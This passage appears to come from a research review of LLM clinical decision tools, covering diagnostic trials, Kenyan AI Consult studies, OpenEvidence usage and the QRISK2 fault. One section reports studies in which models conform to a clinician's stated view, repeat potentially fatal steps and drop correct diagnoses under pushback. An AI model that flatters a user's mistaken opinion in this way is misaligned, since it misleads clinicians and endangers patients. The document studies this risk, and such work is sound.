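An older trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found an even larger gap between a model and its users. The trial gave physicians either GPT-4 or conventional resources. Sánchez reports that those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments in many fields, in which people with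 AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies but on average did slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

Adding everything the assistant recommended would have raised scores in NOHARM, and it would have been a disaster in the ALS case. Over-acceptance and under-use are both failures of the same check, whose purpose is to separate good suggestions from bad ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are sound and 10 are wrong:

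| What the clinician does | Sound suggestions left out | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects 30% of suggestions regardless of merit | 27 | 7 |
| Rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones | 9 | 3 |

A general warning to distrust AI may only move clinicians from the top row to the middle one, where they would accept three fewer wrong suggestions but also 27 fewer good ones. To reach the bottom row, they need knowledge of the subject or a way to check, such as a link to the passage that supports each claim. If a trial with planted errors reports only an average score, without separate results for the sound cases, readers can't tell whether clinicians became more discerning or just more suspicious.

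### The clinician's own view steers the answer

In the experiments described so far, clinicians checked an answer that the AI had produced independently. In practice, doctors often include their own opinion in the question, such as "I think this is pneumonia and plan to start antibiotics. Do you agree?"

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how clinicians' opinions affect a model's answers. They tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models had several settings for how long they reason before answering, so there were 21 versions in all. They ran each version on each case 20 times under three conditions. The prompt contained the case alone, the case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, or the case with a misleading list. The misleading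 list omitted the true diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take. Every prompt instructed the model to do its own analysis.

The models' answers moved closer to the material they were given. When that material included the expert's list, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

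Expert input raised the proportion of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Much of that gain may come from copying, since the expert's list included the correct diagnosis. Misleading input lowered the proportion by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. The proportion fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

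Clinicians had rated the potential harm of each misleading next step, from mild to fatal. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of the 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting 11.1%. A doctor who proposed one of these steps and then saw it in the answer would reasonably take the answer as a second opinion supporting it.

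Clinicians also can't reliably check a model's diagnosis by arguing with it. In a further experiment, the researchers had a simulated clinician challenge the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time the clinician argued for it, but it also switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched to the wrong diagnosis only 5.6% to 7.3% of the time, but they switched to the right one only about 27% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement is therefore very weak evidence that a clinician is right, and a clinician may well be right even when these versions of GPT-5 disagree.

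No clinician took part in these exchanges, although the team found a similar shift when it reused real clinicians' reasoning from an earlier trial and had GPT-4o answer again. Models released since then may resist this shift better. The cases are also diagnostic puzzles, which leave more room for opinion than a question about a drug dose.

This steering undermines the multiplication in the worked example. Suppose clinicians state a mistaken view in 20% of their questions, and the tool answers 10% of those questions wrongly but only 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is then 3.6%, and more than half of its errors go to clinicians who already believe the same thing. These clinicians are the least likely to notice, so a catch rate measured on planted errors, which are unrelated to the reader's prior opinion, would be too high.

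Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports that a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* makes a similar argument, that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. The paper is probably a review by W. Michael Brode, which Bihorac also discusses. The NOHARM result seems to suggest the opposite, since physicians and GPT-5.4 often missed different things. Both can be true, because different errors can cancel out if the clinician and the chatbot work separately and someone compares the results, but are likely to accumulate if each adopts the other's mistakes.

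### Who should answer first

Brode recommends that clinicians make up their own minds before consulting the AI, and wants developers to build this step into their software. For models that easily conform to a user's view, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the AI's independent answer before telling it what they think. A physician can do both, for example by writing down a dose privately and then asking the tool an open question.

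In experiments, having physicians give their opinion before seeing the AI's has helped less than hoped. In a trial that Bihorac describes, 70 US physicians worked through written cases, with either the AI or the physician giving the first opinion. The physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, which was not a significant difference. The AI repeated all of the physician's diagnoses far more often after seeing them, so going first may have protected the physicians' judgement while biasing the AI's.

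In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Writing down their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. A written judgement helps only if the physician then investigates a disagreement instead of deferring to the AI. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask vendors to have a physician and the AI each record an impression of the same case before seeing the other's, and to show what happens when the two differ.

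Lopez and colleagues tested three models after adding a statement of doubt to the clinician's input, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". The statement recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. It also greatly reduced the number of harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs, though less so for potentially fatal steps. The share of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated at least once did not reliably fall. Doctors can easily add such a sentence, but those who most need it feel sure of their reasoning and so may not think to add it.

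The team also ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Across all the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It kept 73.1% of the helpful steps from the expert's list and filtered out 20.5%, so it would prevent some errors of commission but cause more omissions. Twenty runs also cost more than one, and a majority vote can't remove an error that the model makes nearly every time.

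All of these remedies assume that clinicians can still judge an answer. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so other changes may explain the drop. Bihorac reports a preprint on Chinese medical students that tested a tool that asked them to explain their reasoning but gave no answers. A week after losing access to the tool, 24.6% of its users solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of students who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result rests on one case, but it suggests that a tool's design can affect how well its users later think without it.

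### What written cases leave out

Vignettes may make clinicians look more careless than they are. A physician who accepts the ALS diagnosis in a vignette harms nobody, but with a real patient, fear of a mistake might prompt a second look or a call to a neurologist. The physician could also examine the woman's eyelids, or search her record for the electromyogram and find that it didn't exist.

Time pressure works in the other direction. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, with no waiting room, ringing phone or patient asking questions. A clinician in a busy clinic who wants a dose in seconds may not open any links. How far these influences offset each other is unknown, and a more realistic vignette would not settle it, because participants would still know they were in a study.

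Half of the altered group's cases in the Qazi trial contained an error, as did half of all cases in the nudge trial. A physician who notices a bad suggestion early has good reason to distrust the next, but someone who has used a tool for months without seeing a mistake has no such warning and may check less than the trial participants did. Trials could test this by planting one error among a hundred sound answers, but each clinician would then have to work through many cases to provide one useful observation.

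These trials mostly tested diagnoses, and the mistakes were visible on the screen, whereas most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. To study omissions, researchers would have to delete something important from a good answer, such as the instruction to stop an old blood thinner before starting apixaban, and count how many physicians remembered it unprompted.

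## Trials and audits in working clinics

The best evidence on what happens when software gives advice about real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Kenya that built an LLM tool called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. The current version of AI Consult reads the notes as a clinician writes them and gives advice without being asked.

The AI Consult results apply only partly to AI clinical reference tools. AI Consult comments on a plan the clinician has already made. If it wrongly objects to 5 mg of apixaban, the clinician can weigh the objection against her own decision, whereas a physician who asks a reference tool for the dose may have no other answer in mind. AI Consult can also catch a mistake that nobody thought to ask about. Most of its users are clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary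 care. Physicians might use the same advice differently.

### The safety audit

The first version of AI Consult was closer to a reference tool because it answered only on request. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four kinds of feedback. The software then sent the visit's notes to GPT-4o.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit mentioned earlier, in which a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, the reviewers compared the clinician's original notes, the system's advice and the final notes. They found a safety concern in the original notes of 547 visits (37%), so there were many mistakes that good advice could have caught. In 137 of those visits, the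 possible harm was severe or life-threatening.

GPT-4o's advice fully or mostly matched local guidelines in 99% of visits. But in 115 visits (7.8%) it included a harmful recommendation, and the reviewers rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable drugs (54 cases) and omitting a critical possible diagnosis (37). In 50 visits the advice contained invented or inaccurate content, sometimes because the model had misread an abbreviation. For example, it took "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

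Clinicians adopted 25 of the harmful recommendations in full and 42 in part. The advice also removed or reduced a risk in the original notes in 118 visits (8.0%). According to the paper's abstract, it fully removed the risk in all 118, but according to the detailed results, it did so in 67 and only reduced the risk in 51. In another 362 visits, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful advice. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice.

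That comparison probably understates how discerning the clinicians were. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that most were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing could count as having adopted harmful advice. Clinicians who ignored good advice also changed nothing. In 62% of all visits, clinicians made no changes in response to the advice, so some of the gap between 58% and 22% may reflect a habit of leaving notes alone.

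The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. A single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases, and many of them were matters of opinion. The finding that no patient was harmed rests on the network's own follow-up records and incident reports. A patient who got worse and went to another hospital might not appear in either. The audit had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would have been better or worse off without the tool.

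### The quality-improvement study

Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can keep her plan.

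*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this version in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

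Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In absolute terms, the published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so errors remained very common by the raters' standard. However, pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

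OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and selected the 108 physician raters, and several authors work there. The raters did not know which group they were rating, so they could not easily favour the tool, but OpenAI still took part in analysing and reporting the results.

The benefit also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, clinicians with the tool did not make significantly fewer diagnostic or treatment errors. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and coaching. A hospital that provides the software without coaching may see much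 less improvement.

Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they may have learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

The colours were informative but far from reliable. Physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was red, and in 33.6% of those where it was green.

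Staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients in the comparison group. Each group included one death. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the software had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The clinician may never have seen them, because alerts did not display reliably in the early weeks. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version had recorded several red alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one involving a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

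About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who had received unsuitable drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

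### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of an officer's patients were in the same group. Randomising each patient separately would have been impractical, because officers could not forget what they had learned from the tool when they saw a patient assigned to care without it.

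The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patients' group assignments judged each possible failure.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The tool's effect could plausibly have ranged from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to adding one.

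### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw percentages slightly favour the officers without AI, and the adjusted result favours those with it. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly over clinics that have different failure rates. Suppose there are only two clinics, and one treats sicker patients. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
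|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

In each clinic, patients do a fifth better with AI than without it. Yet the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Adjustment removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining the comparisons.

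The real trial had imbalances of this kind. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. With about six officers per clinic, chance and work schedules could easily produce these gaps. Officers also differ in skill and in the patients they see, so a few officers with many failures can shift the raw total.

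The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is less decisive than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These losses are small, but they could affect the result because there were so few failures.

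### Better notes, similar outcomes

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. The last two groups total 42 alerts, or 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases, which suggests underusing good advice was the more common problem, as it was for American physicians in the NOHARM study.

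The panel reviewed only alerts in which GPT-4o had identified a serious problem, so the 4.2% is not an error rate for the whole tool. The sample leaves out any dangerous plan that the tool had marked green.

In a separate review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. They chose antibiotics correctly about as often as officers without it, though few patients had a fever. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the better decisions in its headline, but the trial's main outcome did not improve significantly.

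Better notes may not have led to clearly better outcomes for several reasons. Many primary-care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and 14 days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the earlier study included coaching. Many officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before, because Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. If it had taught them to avoid mistakes, both groups would have benefited, and the trial would have underestimated its effect.

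OpenAI had a smaller part in the trial than in the quality-improvement study. It gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

### A physician in the next room

Reviewers who read a patient's notes cannot know what the clinician failed to write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Nobody treated a patient on the LLM's advice, so the study could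 test the advice without risk to patients but could not measure its effect on their health.

The health workers reported that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54% of the 660 cases. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, but the revisions lowered that share by less than one percentage point, well within the range of chance. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, while tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

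The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After reading the LLM's feedback, health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, with one positive result in each group. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the LLM had advised treating the patient only after a positive test. The health worker instead removed the test and kept the malaria drug, so the plan got worse even though the advice was sound.

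Academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients. They found that the share of plans with errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. The on-site physicians, who had met these patients, found a drop of 3.6 points, which could be chance. The researchers had chosen these cases because the on-site physicians had seen serious harm or a large change in them, so the exact figures don't apply to all patients. High blood pressure seems to explain much of the disagreement. The academics gave more credit for treating it, perhaps because they knew more about the long-term risks or because the on-site physicians had reason to doubt that the treatment would work for those patients.

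This disagreement matters for the Kenyan results because both the 13% reduction in treatment errors and the better plans in the trial are based on physicians' reading of notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of Korom's study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect better documentation rather than better care.

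Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well health workers separated good advice from bad, using a model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. They had GPT-5 compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, of which about half would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and about a third would have moved it further away. The published averages imply that health workers followed 37% of the helpful changes and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so their review did little to separate good advice from bad. The measure is rough because a plan can differ from the physician's and still be reasonable, and because the health workers knew that their choices would not affect the patient.

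### Hospitals and other settings

Comparable trials from richer health systems are hard to find. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review from September 2026, covered AI of all kinds, and 8 of its 20 studies tested a tool in live or prospective use. Most of those 8 were single-centre studies. Some reported large benefits, such as faster treatment of heart attacks, but detecting a heart attack is a much narrower task for software than answering medical questions of any kind.

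Pilots of LLMs in hospitals have mainly measured whether doctors use them. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties had access to a model within the patient record for a month. Eighteen used it daily and five stopped after trying it. The researchers collected no patient outcomes. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that a pilot in a large hospital's emergency department was safe. But clinicians used the tool less and less over four weeks, so this short pilot provided few opportunities to observe harm.

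*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese teaching hospitals. Some of the patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis, which the specialist read for an average of 15 seconds. Consultations fell from 4.4 to 3.1 minutes. The researchers found no systematic difference between specialists' notes with and without the chatbot, and took this as evidence that the specialists had not simply copied its suggestions. Their method looked for overall patterns, so it could have missed a few patients whose doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis.

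A tool closely tied to guidelines still needs checking. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes a newborn-care tool that health workers in rural Kenya used for 550 cases. Experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, leaving about one in ten that were neither.

### Why these trials cannot rule out rare, severe harm

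Agweyu and colleagues describe AI Consult as safe in the Kenyan trial's abstract, but in the discussion they warn that finding no difference between the groups is not evidence that they were equally safe. A trial can miss a real difference if it has low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. The number of patients they need depends on how common the outcome is and how large a change they want to detect. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a large change in a fairly common outcome, and calculated that they needed 9,000 patients. This included a 50% increase to account for clustering, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients.

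Deaths and hospital admissions were much rarer, affecting 14 of the analysed patients with AI Consult (about 3 per 1,000) and 17 of those without it (about 4 per 1,000). The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of more than half in these events to a near doubling.

By a standard calculation, a trial with the same allowance for clustering would need about 17,500 patients, nearly twice as many as this one had, to detect a rise in serious events from 4 to 8 per 1,000. It would need about 210,000 to detect a rise from 4 to 5 per 1,000. Simulations for the Kenyan team similarly indicated that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

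The harm from an AI clinical reference tool could be rarer still. The invented example earlier had 120 injuries per million answers. If each patient's care involved one answer, a trial group of 4,693 patients would average about half an injury. Detecting that increase against a background of 4 serious events per 1,000 patients would take almost nine million patients, even without clustering. The Kenyan trial's upper limit of one extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients equals 1,000 per million, about eight times the rate in the example.

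Researchers need fewer patients if they measure a more common outcome, such as prescribing errors. However, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that outcomes researchers can clearly attribute to an LLM tend to matter less to patients than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes. Improvement can also be hard to judge, since the two groups of physicians in the Nigerian study disagreed about whether the care plans had improved at all.

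A trial can also use a non-inferiority design, which sets a limit in advance on how much extra harm is acceptable and then tests whether the data exclude anything worse. This makes the safety claim explicit, but it does not reduce the number of patients needed when the limit is strict. The Kenyan trial set no such limit.

The remaining option is to investigate serious events one by one. Independent reviewers examined the trial's 33 serious events, including six deaths, and attributed none to AI Consult. Case review can detect a single injury that a comparison of averages would miss, if the tool's role is visible. It works best for errors of commission, where the record contains the bad advice. If a clinician prescribes an unsafe drug in early pregnancy and the tool shows no warning, a reviewer will probably blame the clinician. The reviewer cannot tell whether she would have checked the drug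 herself if she had not expected an alert.

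## Usage records, case reports and surveys

The reviewers in the Kenyan trial knew which officers had the tool, but in ordinary practice a physician may look up a dose on her phone without anyone else knowing. Evidence about everyday use therefore comes mainly from vendors' logs and reports of individual cases. The logs cover millions of questions but don't record what happened to the patients, and case reports describe errors without showing how common they are.

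### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of how US clinicians used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. *When the answer will be there* (Bihorac, Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives the study's totals as about 271 million questions from 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians. The others were nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who asked the most questions per month. According to iamedicale.org, monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, and 90% of users returned from one month to the next.

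The researchers used an LLM to sort the questions by purpose and topic. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

The worked example assumed that half of a tool's wrong answers bear on a decision, which is close to 51.9%. But a question's topic is only a rough guide to whether anyone will act on the answer, since a resident may ask about a treatment while preparing a talk. The share may also depend on how researchers define a clinical decision. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, gave NBC News a figure of 60% while examining 90 million queries, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, which reposted part of the story.

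Published tests don't match this pattern of use well. Most cover diagnosis or exam questions, as iamedicale.org points out. Its conclusion that the tools' reliability on treatment and dosing is still largely unknown is slightly overstated, because the NOHARM cases required full treatment plans. But it is a fair criticism of the planted-error trials, which mostly tested diagnosis.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company. Outsiders would have struggled to do the study without the company's logs, and counts of users leave less room for bias than judgements of quality. The counts also provide a check on the company's claims. Company representatives told NBC News that roughly 650,000 US doctors actively used the tool, but the study counted only 556,200 physicians over two and a half years. The figures may use different definitions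 of a doctor or a user.

The study did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients. Jena also worked on the comparison by Feng and colleagues, which evaluated answers but did not follow patients.

### Questions outside the clinician's own field

Clinicians often asked OpenEvidence about subjects outside their specialty. According to Nonalgorithmic, such questions made up between 35% of the total in one specialty and 88% in emergency medicine. Vendors rely on clinicians to notice wrong answers, which is harder in an unfamiliar field. A dermatologist who looks up a heart drug for a patient with a rash has no remembered dose to compare with the answer, and may miss an error that a cardiologist who regularly prescribes the drug might notice.

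Suppose clinicians catch 80% of errors within their own field and 40% outside it, and errors are equally common in both. They would catch 66% of errors in a specialty where 35% of questions fall outside the field, and about 45% in one where 88% do. The 80% and 40% figures are invented, but some drop of this kind is likely.

The 88% figure probably overstates how unfamiliar the questions are. Emergency physicians treat heart attacks, broken bones and overdoses every day, but a system that sorts questions by topic may classify many questions about these conditions as cardiology, orthopaedics or toxicology. Clinicians also benefit most from a good answer when they know least about the subject, so unfamiliar questions account for much of the tool's benefit.

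Use varied with experience as well as specialty. Physicians within ten years of graduation had a use ratio of 2.54, where 1 means use in proportion to their share of the workforce. The ratio for residents and fellows, who are still in training, was 1.84. A *New York Times* story in the *Miami Herald* describes a night shift at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, when two medical students and a resident were consulting OpenEvidence within seconds of a patient arriving with puzzling symptoms. Their senior colleague, Nicholas Gavin, later learned that a third of the hospital's 9,000 doctors used it regularly.

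The junior clinicians who found only 15.8% of the hallucinations in the *npj Digital Medicine* study may therefore be more like the tool's heaviest users than the experienced physicians in other experiments are.

### Two wrong answers found in Wisconsin

Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches pharmacy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and her colleagues published two examples of OpenEvidence getting drug questions wrong. In one, it gave incorrect dosing recommendations for a heart medication. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes the dose as dangerously high. In the other, it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

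WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice on a librarians' blog, says the team found the inaccuracies by entering specific drug questions, so these appear to be test results, not reports of injured patients. It highlights errors in how the tool summarised its sources, a problem it says researchers have largely overlooked.

The heart drug error has a fair chance of being stopped before it reaches a patient, because pharmacists look for doses above the usual maximum and prescribing software often flags them. No similar check exists for citing a study that enrolled the wrong kind of patient. An audit like the one by Lotan and colleagues would miss this error because the citation would be genuine. To catch it, someone would have to open the paper and notice that its patients differed from the one in the clinic.

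Two examples show that such errors happen, but not how often, because researchers looking for mistakes publish the ones they find. Pharmacists have also run tests with a fixed set of questions. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) found two such tests that included OpenEvidence.

Surbaugh and Moeller asked four tools about starting doses of long-acting antipsychotic injections and about what to do when a patient misses a dose. OpenEvidence answered 95% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%. Most of the tools' errors concerned missed doses, where the advice usually depends on how late the patient is. OpenEvidence gave one wrong answer, which implies only about 20 questions, so its true error rate on such questions could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

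In the second test, Ipema and colleagues gave five chatbots 30 drug questions that pharmacists at a drug information service had already answered. Three pharmacists scored the replies out of 25 for qualities such as completeness, relevance and freedom from false information. OpenEvidence scored highest of the chatbots, at 17.82, ahead of ChatGPT at 15.72, but all five scored significantly lower than the service's answers. The service's pharmacists specialise in such questions, so the result doesn't mean that OpenEvidence is worse than what a busy physician would otherwise use.

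### One software fault and 270,000 patients

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Its failure in 2016 is a well-documented case of one reference error affecting many patients, though QRISK2 involves no language model. The company ClinRisk developed the calculator, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, a patient record system for general practices. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, estimated that the fault could have affected 35% of practices since 2009, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016).

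The fault was in the connection between the calculator and the record. General practices store diagnoses and other facts as codes, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne, so the software needed a table to match them. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the tool already lacked some codes before the company integrated it, and that mistakes in the table made the problem worse. If the code for a family history of heart disease had no match, for example, the calculator would ignore that history and the score would be too low.

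Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that QRISK2 scores could be wrong when the calculator was filled in automatically from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score, as did those who used the online version. Testing QRISK2 on its own would not have revealed the fault. OpenEvidence's new connection to patient records could have the same kind of fault, and a benchmark of written questions would not detect it.

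Most of the errors were small, but a small error can change treatment when a patient is near a threshold. English guidance recommended offering statins to people with a ten-year risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were ineffective or unsuitable. A man with a true risk of 10.4% but a score of 9.6% might never have been offered a statin. A patient whose score was wrongly above 10% might have taken one for years without needing it.

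TPP put the number of patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. It said that general practitioners could review most of them from their records, and that only a "handful" had crossed a treatment threshold and needed another appointment. MHRA (2016) described the overall risk to these patients as low.

Some of the errors had gone uncorrected for about seven years. Doctors were supposed to combine the score with their own judgement, and TPP called the calculator an "advisory tool", much as AI vendors leave the final decision to clinicians. But a doctor who sees a score of 9.6% has no way to tell that it should be 10.4%. The response was also slow once TPP knew of a problem. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP sent GPs lists of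 patients on 29 April 2016. TPP disabled the calculator in May, on the regulator's orders.

Practices could at least find the affected patients, because the scores were in their records and TPP could run the corrected calculator and list everyone whose result had changed. NHS England told doctors to start with people who were not taking statins and whose risk had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. A national information centre traced patients who had since moved to practices with other software.

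It was hard to tell how many people the fault had harmed. The new scores used current data, so some had risen only because the patients were older. Statins had already lowered some patients' cholesterol, so doctors could not tell what those patients' untreated scores would have been. The official statements give no number of heart attacks or strokes.

A vendor that discovered an outdated drug guideline in an AI tool's index would have difficulty identifying the patients affected. It could search its logs for clinicians who had asked about the drug, but a question typed into a free app often doesn't identify the patient. The vendor would also need to have saved the original answers, because the same question might produce a different answer after a model update.

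### How often clinicians check

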